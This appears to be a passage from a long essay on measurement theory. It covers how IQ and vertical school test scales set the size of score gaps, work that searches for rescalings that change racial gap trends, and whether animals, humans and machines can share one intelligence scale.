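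David Krantz, one of the theory's main developers, and Thomas Wallsten wrote the other reply. They admitted that conjoint measurement had produced far fewer scales than they once expected, but called the expectation unrealistic. They argued that people measured lengths and weights successfully long before anyone wrote down axioms for it, and that axioms are mainly useful for exposing hidden assumptions. They rejected Trendler's claim that psychology has no interval scales, citing work on loudness, colour and choice. These are good examples, but none is a scale of intelligence. In perception, an experimenter can set the physical stimulus precisely, which is the kind of control that Trendler says is missing for abilities.

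A reader of Andrew Gelman's blog post *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019) raised another objection. Trendler seems to require that equal levels of an attribute always produce equal results, but physical instruments don't meet that standard either, since no two readings of a needle are ever quite the same. Trendler's objection is therefore best taken as a matter of degree. Psychologists can control test conditions somewhat, and the axioms tolerate some noise if the sample is large. So few people have tried that we don't know how much control is enough for ability tests.

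### Animals and machines in the same table

All of these tests of ability used human subjects. No published test of the cancellation axioms appears to have put people in the same data table as animals or machines. The closest work on animals is a 2020 note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, a newsletter for users of the Rasch model, but it concerns measuring pain, which is not an ability. Some researchers now fit Rasch-type models to AI systems' results, but that is not the same as testing the axioms.

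A table that mixed people, animals and machines would fail single cancellation, the weakest axiom, before anyone tested double cancellation. Single cancellation requires every item to rank the participants in the same order. Seed-hiding birds remember hiding places better than most people do, but those people are better at arithmetic. A pocket calculator multiplies better than the people or the birds but can't remember where a seed is hidden. The rankings differ so clearly that no statistical test is needed.

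A researcher could drop the tasks on which the ranking changes. The remaining table would pass single cancellation because the researcher had chosen the tasks to make it pass, and its scale would describe success on those tasks only.

The table would also need tasks at which neighbouring minds sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Perline and colleagues left out the eight parolees with perfect scores because the Rasch model gives no finite estimate for someone who passes every item or none. A chimpanzee that fails every item on a human test, or a machine that passes every one, would be left out for the same reason, although these are the minds whose distances from ours people most want to compare.

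## How rescaling human test scores changes the size of gaps

The choice of scale matters even when all the test-takers are human. On an ordinary school test or IQ test, people broadly agree about who did better than whom, but testers still have to decide how far apart to place the scores. Different decisions give different answers about which gaps are large and which are growing.

### How testers make an IQ score

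The publisher of an IQ test first gives it to a large sample that represents the population at each age. Statisticians rank the raw scores within each age group and work out what percentage of the group each score beats. They then find the point z on a normal curve that has the same percentage below it, counted in standard deviations from the middle, and set

IQ = 100 + 15z.

Someone who scores higher than 84% of people their age is one standard deviation above average and gets an IQ of 115. Scoring higher than 97.7% gives an IQ of 130, and scoring higher than 99.9% gives 146.

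Suppose the people at the 50th, 84th and 97.7th percentiles solve 30, 45 and 48 of the puzzles on a test. The gaps between them are 15 and 3 puzzles, but each gap is 15 IQ points. If the publisher adds ten hard puzzles and only the third person solves them, the upper gap grows to 13 puzzles. The three IQs stay the same as long as their percentile ranks don't change.

That is an advantage over counting puzzles, because the test's mix of puzzles is arbitrary. But the two steps are equal only because the statisticians spaced the ranks along a normal curve. If they did the same with the wealth of American households, households at those three percentiles would get 100, 115 and 130, although the second gap in dollars is much larger than the first.

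### A unit that belongs to a population

Fifteen IQ points are one standard deviation of a particular population's scores, so the unit can change when the population does. The psychologist Louis Thurstone made this objection in the 1920s in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*. The usual unit for educational scales came from the spread of scores among the middle half of pupils, and Thurstone argued that it lacked constancy, the one thing a unit needs, because it varied from one age to another.

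The same gap in height can be a different number of standard deviations at different ages. *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) gives the heights of 160 boys measured repeatedly as they grew up. The standard deviation was 5.3 centimetres at age 8, 7.9 at 14 and 6.5 at 18, so a lead of 10 centimetres was 1.9 standard deviations at 8, 1.3 at 14 and 1.5 at 18. At 14, when heights varied most, some boys had finished their growth spurt and others hadn't started.

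The unit causes more trouble outside the population that defines it. A giraffe 5 metres tall is about 50 standard deviations taller than the average 18-year-old boy. This is true because centimetres continue past the tallest boy, and a standard deviation here is just 6.5 cm. IQ points have no such underlying unit and are based only on rank. By the formula, the highest-ranked of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and no rank exists above that. An IQ of 300 would belong to one person in about 10⁴⁰, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

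Someone who says that a machine is ten standard deviations above the best human could name a scale with its own unit, such as puzzles solved per hour, and use the human standard deviation as a convenient multiple of that unit. Her claim would then be like the one about the giraffe. She could also stipulate a curve and extend it to imaginary people, as the AI Futures Project does, but the shape of the curve then determines how far away the threshold is. She can't mean that the machine is ten steps of intelligence higher, each as large as the step from IQ 100 to IQ 115, unless she has a way to tell which steps above the human range are equal to that one.

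### Scales that span several school grades

School tests have a milder form of this problem. Third-graders and eighth-graders take different tests, so the difference between their scores means little until testers link the tests. A *vertical scale* is a single scale that covers several grades, and testers usually build one by giving neighbouring grades some of the same items.

Derek Briggs, who studies educational measurement, works through the steps with simulated pupils in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*. The grade 3 and grade 4 tests share ten items. On the easiest, 77.0% of third-graders and 85.6% of fourth-graders answer correctly. Thurstone's 1925 method converts these percentages into points on a normal curve, 0.74 and 1.06. Fitting a line through all ten items puts the grades 0.34 apart. Briggs had built a gap of 0.8 into the simulation, measured on the Rasch model's log-odds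 scale.

A difference in units is harmless by itself, like the difference between inches and centimetres. In Briggs's second simulation, pupils gained 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over three successive years, and a Rasch scale recovered gains of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. The linking works well when the test model is true and its ability scale is the one people want.

Other scales may fit the answers just as well, though. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, describes one that Frederic Lord, the author of the football story, constructed in 1975. Lord was using a more flexible model than Rasch's, in which items also differ in how sharply they separate strong pupils from weak ones. He replaced the ability θ with a cubic function of it and adjusted the rest of the model to match, so that it predicted exactly the same answers. Up to a constant multiple, equal steps of ability then have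 these sizes:

| Step in θ | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size on Lord's scale | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.42 | 2.05 |

The top step is about three times as large as the bottom one. For three pupils at −2, 0 and 1.5 on the original scale, the lower gap is larger (2 versus 1.5), but on Lord's scale the upper gap is larger (2.36 versus 1.67). Lord saw no firm basis for preferring either scale as a measure of ability.

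### Do strong pupils pull away from weak ones?

The choice of scale also affects whether the spread between strong and weak pupils appears to widen with age. Traditionally, testers reported progress in *grade equivalents*, where a score of 6 means the level of the median sixth-grader. On those scales, and on Thurstone's, the spread grew with age. In the 1980s, the psychometrician Wendy Yen and others compared them with scales from item response models such as Rasch's and found that, on the same or similar data, the spread on the item response scales stayed constant or shrank.

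Schulz and Nicewander showed how the same pupils can produce both results. They assumed that the standard deviation of ability is 1 in every grade from 1 to 12 and that average ability rises more and more slowly. The standard deviation in grade equivalents then rises from 0.68 to 2.0, because each later grade adds less ability and the same lead in ability therefore corresponds to more grades.

They found the same effect in the boys' heights, which they converted into *age equivalents*, the ages at which those heights are typical.

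| Age | Spread in centimetres | Spread in age equivalents (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| 14 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

Between ages 14 and 18, the boys' heights moved closer together in centimetres but further apart in age equivalents. Being 7 centimetres below average puts an 8-year-old about one year behind and an 18-year-old three years behind, because boys of 18 have almost stopped growing. Both measures are correct. People prefer centimetres for most purposes because they add up when rods are laid end to end, but there is no comparable reason to prefer one scale for ability tests.

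Researchers have continued to disagree about how the spread of scores changes with grade. In *Practical Issues in Vertical Scaling*, Harris cites some studies in which the spread increased, some in which it decreased, and some in which it remained stable. In *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods and item response theory*, Williams, Pommerich and Thissen (1998) put the same North Carolina maths tests on several scales and found that the trend depended on the scaling method.

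*A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) collected the vertical scales of 16 American states for grades 3 to 8. The spread of reading scores in grade 8 was 0.62 times the spread in grade 3 in Florida, and 1.29 times in Wisconsin. Most states had much smaller changes. Some of this variation may be real, since the states used different tests and taught different material.

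Some of the growth on these scales, however, came from adjustments to the scores. In two states, the average score was lower in one grade than in the grade below, so the states and their contractors raised the upper grade's scores to fit a smooth curve. A well-known textbook allows such adjustments when they match the growth that a test's developers expect. Dadey and Briggs point out that developers could then produce any pattern of growth they liked, which suggests that the scales show only the order of scores.

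In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) avoided differences between states by building eight vertical scales from the same Colorado reading tests. How growth appeared depended on how much each scale stretched or compressed the scores, but there was little sign that the spread of scores shrank on any of them. Yen had already written in *Vertical Scaling and No Child Left Behind* that the shrinkage disappeared as tests and software improved. If she is right, some of the shrinkage in the 1980s was an estimation error. Correcting it wouldn't remove the disagreement with grade equivalents, because their spread widens even when the spread of ability is constant.

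Growth slowed in later grades on all eight Colorado scales and on the reading scales of 15 of the 16 states. On a grade-equivalent scale, however, the median pupil gains exactly one unit a year by definition. Anyone who claims that learning slows down therefore has to explain why grade equivalents are the wrong scale for the purpose.

Even the choice of shared items affects the size of the gap between grades. In *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, Student, Briggs and Davis (2025) found that gaps between grades on a maths test for grades 3 to 7 looked much larger when the shared items came from the upper grade's test than when they came from the lower grade's. A likely reason is that upper-grade items cover topics the younger pupils haven't been taught yet. Yen compares a vertical scale to a folding ruler that has some loose hinges and bends as the mix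 of skills changes from grade to grade.

### Searching through the possible scales

One can also search for the scales that make a gap grow most and least, instead of comparing only a handful. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang did this for American reading tests in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013). Earlier research had found that black pupils were only modestly behind white pupils on entering kindergarten, but that the gap then widened quickly. Bond and Lang asked whether the gap would still grow if the scale were changed. These tests measure reading skills that children learn at home and at school, and the results are not evidence about inborn ability.

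The test scores came from two surveys, the Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, whose sample had 11,414 pupils. The first had few enough possible scores that a computer could move each one up or down, as long as the order stayed the same. For the second, the computer searched through smooth increasing curves with several bends to rescale the scores. The gap is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of all pupils' scores in that grade.

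| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth survey, published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| Youth survey, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Youth survey, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
| Early Childhood, published scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Early Childhood, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| Early Childhood, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |

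In the Youth survey, the gap grows more than tenfold or nearly closes, depending on the scale. The extreme scales there look strange, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, but Bond and Lang note that such a scale would be reasonable if young pupils differed mainly in whether they could recognise letters, recognise words, and understand what they read. On the test, pupils had to pass a section on recognising words before they could attempt the one on comprehension.

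They also looked for less arbitrary scales by choosing those on which an early test best predicted a later one. On these scales, the gap in the Early Childhood survey grew by 0.26 instead of 0.35, and all of the growth came after first grade. In the Youth survey, the gap fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19. These scales are easier to justify than the extreme ones, but predicting another test score doesn't show that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of reading ability.

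In another check, Bond and Lang kept every pupil's rank the same from kindergarten to third grade and changed only the spacing between ranks, following the published scale. The gap still grew by 0.09 or 0.13, depending on which grade's ranks they used.

On every scale tested, the gap at the start of kindergarten disappeared after adjusting for a few facts about pupils' families, such as parents' social and economic position and the number of children's books at home. Black pupils were then slightly ahead, by 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations. The adjusted gap in third grade depended on the scale. It was about 0.3 standard deviations on three of the scales but only 0.17 on the one with the least growth.

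### Gaps measured by rank alone

Andrew Ho, a specialist in educational statistics, has promoted gap measures that don't depend on the spacing between scores. One starts with the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. If that chance is 76%, the gap is 1, because two normal curves one standard deviation apart would give the same chance. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the 76% as long as it keeps them in the same order. The conversion from 76% to 1 relies on the normal curve, but it can't change which of two gaps is larger.

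Bond and Lang explain why rank-based measures can miss changes in the size of a gap. In a simplified version of their example, a test has four levels, a, b, c and d, from lowest to highest. One group has pupils at a and c, and the other has pupils at b and c. A year later every pupil has moved up one level, so the first group is at b and d and the second is at c and d. The groups' relative ranks are the same, so a rank-based measure shows no change. But the difference between their averages has gone from half the step from a to b to half the step from b to c. If the second step is larger, the gap in achievement has grown.

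A rank-based measure therefore gives a definite answer, but it measures how much two groups overlap rather than the size of the gap between them. Overlap is often what people want to know. Like win rates, a rank-based measure can't compare the gaps between three minds when each always beats the one below it.

### Anchoring scores to later outcomes

The spacing between scores can also be based on an outcome that matters outside the test. Bond and Lang, in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score in that grade eventually completed. Equal steps on the new scale therefore represent equal differences in average education completed.

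After Bond and Lang corrected for error in test scores, the anchored gap was large in every grade and roughly constant. Before the correction, it still seemed to grow rapidly in the early grades, particularly in reading. Luck and bad days add error to scores, and this error makes an anchored gap look too small. Some pupils with low scores read better than their scores suggest and some with high scores read worse, so the two groups' later education differs less than it would if scores measured reading skill exactly. The less reliable a test is, the more it understates the gap, so a constant gap can seem to grow if later tests are more reliable.

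Expressing each grade's scores in that grade's own standard deviations can hide growth in a gap that would be visible on an anchored scale. Suppose the gap between two groups grows from 0.5 to 0.75 on an anchored scale from one grade to the next, while the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5. The gap is then 0.5 standard deviations in both grades.

However, anchoring scores to a different outcome may give a different scale. If each extra year of education raises income by more than the last, score gaps that are equal in years of education will be unequal in income. Someone who anchors scores to education is making a claim about education, which is clearer but narrower than a claim about ability.

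Lord (1957) argued in *Interpretation of Educational Test Scores* that researchers can measure growth despite difficulties with scales, so long as they specify the scale on which their conclusion holds. The later searches let researchers check how much a conclusion depends on the scale. In the Early Childhood survey, the reading gap didn't shrink on any scale that Bond and Lang found, so we can be fairly confident that it didn't shrink. In the Youth survey, whether the gap grew or shrank depends on the scale, so a researcher who reports results only on the published scale leaves out the most important assumption.

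### Thurstone's absolute zero

Thurstone hoped to find a scale of intelligence with a true zero as well as equal steps, which would let him say that one child is twice as intelligent as another. In 1928 he used his own scaling method to compare the average scores of children of different ages with the spread of scores at each age. Both rose with age, and when he plotted one against the other, the points lay close to a straight line. He extended the line down to the level where the spread would be zero. A spread can't be negative, so he took this level to be zero intelligence, and he placed it around birth or shortly before.

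The argument gives the wrong answer for height, where the true zero is known. Between the ages of 3 and 8, the average height in Schulz and Nicewander's data rises from 95.4 to 128.8 centimetres. The standard deviation rises almost linearly with the average, from 3.4 to 5.3 centimetres. Extending that line downward gives a standard deviation of zero at an average height of about 36 centimetres. Treating this point as zero height would make the average 8-year-old 56% taller than the average 3-year-old, when the correct figure is 35%. The false zero looks plausible because a boy reaches 36 centimetres some time before birth.

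Thurstone's line also depends on his scale. If the spread is proportional to the distance above his zero, taking the logarithm of that distance makes the spread the same at every age, so the line is flat and never reaches a spread of zero. Item response scales on which the spread stays constant or shrinks with age give no zero either. His method could turn an interval scale into a ratio scale if people already accepted the interval scale and also accepted that intelligence and its spread reach zero together. Neither condition held, and psychologists never adopted his zero for a ratio scale.

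### Is IQ close enough to an interval scale?

One measurement expert discussed Bond and Lang's paper with colleagues and found them divided between "that is deeply disturbing" and "that cannot be important". The second reaction has some merit. In 1966 Robert Thorndike, the son of Edward Thorndike, admitted that testers usually have little support for assuming equal units. He thought this did little harm in "rough and ready" studies of how one thing relates to another, but was much more serious in studies of changes in scores.

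A calculation supports his claim. Suppose each 15-point step in IQ adds 1.65 times as much true intelligence as the step below it. The gap between 100 and 130 would then be 2.7 times the gap between 70 and 100, although both are 30 IQ points. Yet true intelligence and IQ would still correlate at 0.94. If IQ correlates at 0.50 with a normally distributed measure of success at work, true intelligence would correlate with it at 0.47, a difference that a psychologist studying which tests predict success could ignore.

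There is also some direct evidence about the spacing. In 1990 the psychologists Mark Coward and Paul Sackett looked for curvature in the relation between ability scores and job performance across 174 studies, and found it about as often as would be expected by chance. A straight-line relation would give researchers a reason to prefer one spacing to another, although most measures of job performance are supervisors' ratings, whose own spacing is doubtful. The Danish intelligence test offers similar evidence, since a program that fitted its own curve produced abilities close to Rasch's.

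Defenders of IQ also argue that many small influences tend to add up to a normal curve, as they roughly do for adult height. That makes the normal curve a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't establish the spacing. If the influences multiply instead, the attribute follows a skewed curve with a long upper tail, and its logarithm follows a normal curve.

For the middle of the human range, it is reasonable to treat IQ as more than a ranking. If every IQ point between 70 and 130 is worth less than three times as much as any other, the gap from 85 to 130 is larger than the gap from 70 to 85, because it contains three times as many points. The same assumption doesn't establish that the gap from 100 to 130 is larger than the gap from 80 to 100, because it contains only 1.5 times as many points. Comparing gaps that involve a mind that outscores everyone in the population would require knowing what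 a point is worth in a range where nobody has ever had a score.

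## Comparisons of animals, humans and machines on one scale

IQ norms stop at the highest-ranked person and exclude every mind that can't take the test, so comparing a mouse, a human and a machine requires another scale. Anyone who makes a claim about the gaps between them assumes that all three share a single attribute and can be ranked on it. One has to check both assumptions before asking about the scale's spacing.

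### The argument that AI is strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Reducing this to one number would require dividing all tasks into types, scoring a mind on each type, deciding how much each type counts, and combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can do this without arbitrary choices, so if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

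Choosing tasks that matter to people wouldn't remove the arbitrariness. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories and can't detect electric fields in water, as some fish can. Performance also depends on the environment, since a language model achieves nothing on a server without power and a person would achieve little at the bottom of the sea. IQ tests don't help either, because at best their scores correlate with some broader ability within one species.

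Chilson and Schwitzgebel call humanlike minds *familiar* intelligence and AI *strange* intelligence. A strange intelligence may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and it may make mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. On a single scale, that mistake would seem to put an image-recognition program far below human level. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody counts as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

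Things that work very differently can still be compared. Horses and motorbikes, for example, both have a top speed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the alien aspects of language models, notes that researchers can regard an AI as radically non-human and still compare it with people in reasoning, planning or learning. The argument against a single scale therefore depends mainly on the claim about weights.

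Model X and Model Y must also rank two minds, or two gaps between minds, in a different order. Different numbers aren't enough, since Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers too. Sometimes both models will rank minds in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric of narrowness. The models are less likely to rank gaps in the same order.

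### Why equal weights don't help

A change of weights can reverse a gap comparison, and weighting all abilities equally does not solve this problem, because what counts as equal depends on the units. For example, if an index adds the number of items a mind can remember to the number of sums it can solve in a given time, counting sums per hour instead of per minute gives arithmetic more weight.

| | Chimpanzee | Human | Machine | Lower gap | Upper gap |
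|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items remembered | 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Sums in one minute | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Sums in five minutes | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 25 | 9 | 12 |

When testers count sums per minute, the human is further above the chimpanzee than the machine is above the human. When they count sums per five minutes, the machine's lead is the larger one, although all three minds work at the same speed as before. If the testers allow k minutes, the upper gap minus the lower gap is

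(2 − 4) + k(2 − 1) = k − 2,

so the comparison reverses at two minutes.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation doesn't solve the problem, because human and chimpanzee standard deviations would give different weights. And if no chimpanzee solves any sums, the chimpanzee standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible.

Which gap is larger also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose they replace the one-minute arithmetic test with separate tests of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and each mind scores the same on all four as on the original. The totals become 4, 12 and 22, and the upper gap is now larger (10 against 8). Nothing about the minds determines whether arithmetic should count as one ability or four.

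### Orders that need no weights

One mind *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Dominance depends only on the order of scores within each task, so rescaling a task's scores doesn't affect dominance as long as their order stays the same. If one mind dominates another, every index that adds the scores with positive weights ranks the dominant mind higher.

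Few pairs of species meet this condition. Hot Air's *Are humans definitely smarter than apes?* (2016) describes an experiment in Kyoto in which chimpanzees did better than humans at a competitive computer game, a little like rock-paper-scissors, where each player had to anticipate the other's moves. One such result means that humans don't dominate chimpanzees, however many other tasks humans win. Dominance therefore doesn't rank the two species, but a claim about gaps in intelligence requires an order that ranks any two minds.

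A natural response is to ignore a few exceptions. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". But "virtually all" involves counting domains, so it depends on how one divides them. If "more intelligent" means "better at most tasks", the order may even go round in a circle:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
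| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting wins gives no consistent order. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem is hard to avoid when combining voters' rankings of candidates, and his theorem also applies to combining rankings of minds on different tasks. If a rule uses only the rankings on each task, always gives a consistent order of three or more minds, respects unanimous rankings, and compares any two minds without regard to the others, then it must let a single task decide every comparison. Adding up scores avoids Arrow's result because it uses more than rankings, but it brings back the problem of choosing units for each task.

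A machine that beat every person at every task would dominate all of them, which would satisfy Chalmers's definition of AI+ without any need to weight the tasks. Its dominance wouldn't show how far above people it was. Even if humans also dominated chimpanzees, the machine's lead over humans could be larger than the human lead over chimpanzees on one index and smaller on another.

### What correlated abilities add

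The best argument for a single dimension is that abilities tend to correlate. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. If abilities correlated perfectly, any weighting of them would produce the same ranking.

Actual correlations are much weaker. When two abilities follow normal curves and correlate at r, the chance that two random people come in the same order on both is

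1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If two abilities correlate at r = 0.5, they rank one pair of people in three in opposite orders. Even at r = 0.8, the orders differ for about one pair in five. The orders match more often for people who are far apart. If r is 0.5 and two people differ by three standard deviations on one ability, their order on the other ability is reversed only about 11% of the time. Correlations therefore support a rough order that is most reliable for widely separated minds, but they don't measure the distances between those minds.

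In *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011), Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of behaviour in 62 primate species, including tool use, innovation and learning from others, and adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, and a single component accounted for about 65% of the variation.

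These correlations come from something about primates that machines may not share, perhaps that larger or better-developed brains help with many tasks at once. A pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic gives no reason to expect it to be good at finding food or understanding speech. Finding out whether abilities correlate across AI systems requires data on those systems.

### Children and apes on the same tests

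In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that works. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following someone's gaze.

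| | Orangutans | Chimpanzees | Children | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 59% | 68% | 68% | 9 points | 0 points |
| Social tasks | 33–36% | 33–36% | 74% | 3 points at most | about 40 points |

On the physical tasks, chimpanzees are further above orangutans than children are above chimpanzees. On the social tasks, the gap between children and chimpanzees is much the larger of the two. When the two domains are averaged, the gap between chimpanzees and orangutans is larger only if social tasks get less than about a fifth of the weight. The overall gap between children and chimpanzees is about 20 points if each domain counts equally and about 15 if each task does, because there are more physical tasks.

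A success rate is an ordinal measure of the underlying ability, since easier or harder hiding places would change the percentages by unequal amounts. But order is enough for one comparison of gaps here. If children and chimpanzees are equal on the physical tasks, their gap there is zero, which is smaller than any positive gap in any units. So the children's lead is greater in the social domain, at least on these tasks and if their near-equality on the physical ones is treated as exact.

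The way the tests were run may partly explain the social gap. Humans ran them, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the gaze and gestures of another species. The children were also very young. Adults would presumably pass nearly every task, so the battery can't measure how far adults are above chimpanzees.

Herrmann and colleagues later analysed differences between individuals, in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010). In both species, spatial tasks formed a separate group. The chimpanzees' other results fitted a single factor, while the children's split into a physical and a social one. This is evidence against one general ability explaining the results within both species, and it makes placing chimpanzees and children on a single scale harder to defend.

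### Counting trials to learn

Researchers can also count how many practice trials different species need to learn the same task, which at least gives every species the same unit. They often use the *oddity problem*, in which an animal sees three objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one. The object that is odd on one trial may be one of the matching pair on the next, so the animal can't succeed by always picking the same object.

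Some evidence suggests that oddity problems test intelligence. Payne (1972), in *A Developmental Analysis of the Comparative Difficulty Level of Oddity*, tested 72 children and found that those who did better on oddity problems also tended to score higher on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns. Performance on simpler problems about colour and shape hardly correlated with Raven's scores.

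Figures circulating online, credited to a 1960s psychology paper, give 1,470 trials for monkeys, 1,310 for chimpanzees, 760 for children aged four to six and 138 for the best humans. The table compares the gap between children and the best humans with the gap between chimpanzees and children, and with the gap between monkeys and children.

| Measure | Chimpanzees to children | Children to best humans | Upper ÷ lower | Monkeys to children | Upper ÷ lower |
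|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 550 | 622 | 1.1 | 710 | 0.9 |
| Natural logarithm of trials | 0.54 | 1.71 | 3.1 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| Learning rate (1,000 ÷ trials) | 0.55 | 5.93 | 10.7 | 0.64 | 9.3 |

With chimpanzees, the upper gap is larger on all three measures, from barely larger to more than ten times as large. Squaring the trial counts would make the lower gap about twice the upper one. With monkeys, an ordinary choice of measure can reverse which gap is larger. The range among humans is smaller than the gap from monkeys to children when measured in trials, but more than twice as large when measured in logarithms.

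Each measure is reasonable. Trials show how much practice a learner saves, logarithms show by what factor the practice shrinks, and rates show how quickly learning happens. The rate is further justified if learning is sudden. Payne recounts a 1956 experiment which found that children chose at random until they hit on the rule. If a learner has the same chance p of hitting on the rule in every trial, the average number of trials is 1/p, so the learning rate is 1,000p. On this model, p is 0.08% for chimpanzees, 0.13% for children and 0.72% for the best humans. In Noble and Thomas's *Oddity learning in the squirrel monkey*, the monkeys improved more gradually, with correct first choices rising from 51% to 81%. However, an average over several sudden learners could also rise gradually.

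Trial counts have a true zero and an exact unit, but as a measure of learning ability they are ordinal at best, and only when every species gets the same procedure. In *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983), four squirrel monkeys needed an average of 970 trials, and individuals ranged from 520 to 1,200. Compared with the figures above, they would seem to be better learners than chimpanzees. Thomas and Frost also cite a 1961 experiment with a harder version, in which the two non-odd objects were similar but not identical. Apes learned it in 530 to 640 trials, about half the 1,310 reported for chimpanzees.

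Results for children vary even more. Payne cites a 1963 study in which more than half of the five- and six-year-olds made six correct choices in a row within 54 trials. That is far fewer than the 138 trials credited to the best humans, so the procedure can affect the result more than the difference between a small child and the best adults does.

### Ranking species by their results

In *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?*, Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson (2006) combined experiments with incompatible procedures by using only how non-human primate genera (groups of closely related species) ranked in each one. The experiments covered nine kinds of task, including oddity problems, tool use, detours around barriers and remembering where food was. They then used a statistical model to estimate the overall abilities that best explained the rankings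 of 24 genera.

Some genera did consistently better than others, and great apes did better than other primates. The model showed little sign that particular genera were especially good at particular kinds of task. This is good evidence for a common order, since the genera could have ranked differently on different kinds of task.

The model also gives each genus a number, but the spacing between numbers again depends on an assumed curve, in this case a normal curve for chance variation in the results. The evidence therefore supports an ordinal scale, with ties where the data can't separate two genera. The scale doesn't cover humans or machines, because the data include neither.

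Thomas (1986), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, was less optimistic about broader rankings. He wrote that he could not answer the centuries-old question of whether dogs are smarter than cats. One difficulty is that species differ in how they learn as well as in how fast. Primates, for example, seem better than other mammals at applying a rule from one type of task to another. According to *Evolution of Intelligence*, such differences are worth finding, but there is no apparent axis on which to compare them, the same problem that Michell's heterogeneous orders raise.

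Thomas preferred to rank the types of learning themselves, in eight levels from getting used to a repeated stimulus to using logical relations between concepts. All vertebrates may reach level 5. Several birds and mammals have reached level 6, and some non-human primates level 7. The scale is ordinal by construction, so the step from level 5 to 6 has no size to compare with the step from 6 to 7.

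### The hypothesis that other vertebrates are equal

The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed in the 1980s that non-human vertebrates may not differ in intelligence, either in degree or in kind. He treated this as a null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence refuted it. When one species does worse than another on a test, the cause may be what he called a contextual variable, such as poor eyesight, lack of interest in the reward or difficulty handling the apparatus. He made an exception for humans and suggested that language alone might explain their superiority.

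Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, also defended comparisons between distantly related species. Macphail's hypothesis implies that fish, birds and apes all have the same intelligence and use it in different circumstances. Critics had objected that each species' ways of learning are adapted to its own surroundings and so cannot properly be compared.

Contextual variables deserve attention in comparisons between species. Noble and Thomas (1985) gave college students the same six oddity problems that squirrel monkeys had attempted. The order of difficulty differed between the two species, which violates single cancellation. The order may have differed because squirrel monkeys see colours differently, not because of any difference in intelligence.

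Other results are harder to attribute to contextual factors. In 1966, psychologists trained three cats, three raccoons, three monkeys and three chimpanzees on oddity problems with identical objects and procedures. The monkeys and chimpanzees learned them, but no cat or raccoon did within 4,800 trials. Macphail could reply that the procedure suited primates, and results from a single task can't rule that out. The consistency that Deaner and his colleagues found is stronger evidence, because contextual factors would have to hold back the same genera in many kinds of task to explain it. But their data cover only primates, so they can't show whether a rat is more intelligent than a goldfish.

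If lampreys, mice and apes were equally intelligent, as Macphail's view implies, some disputed gap comparisons would need no interval scale. Every strictly increasing change of numbers preserves equality as well as order, so the gap between lampreys and apes would be zero on every scale, and smaller than the gap between apes and humans. Darwin's claim that the interval between lamprey and ape is wider would be false. The best human would also be as far above a chimpanzee as above a mouse, so a machine that was as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse would lead by only the gap between that human and a chimpanzee.

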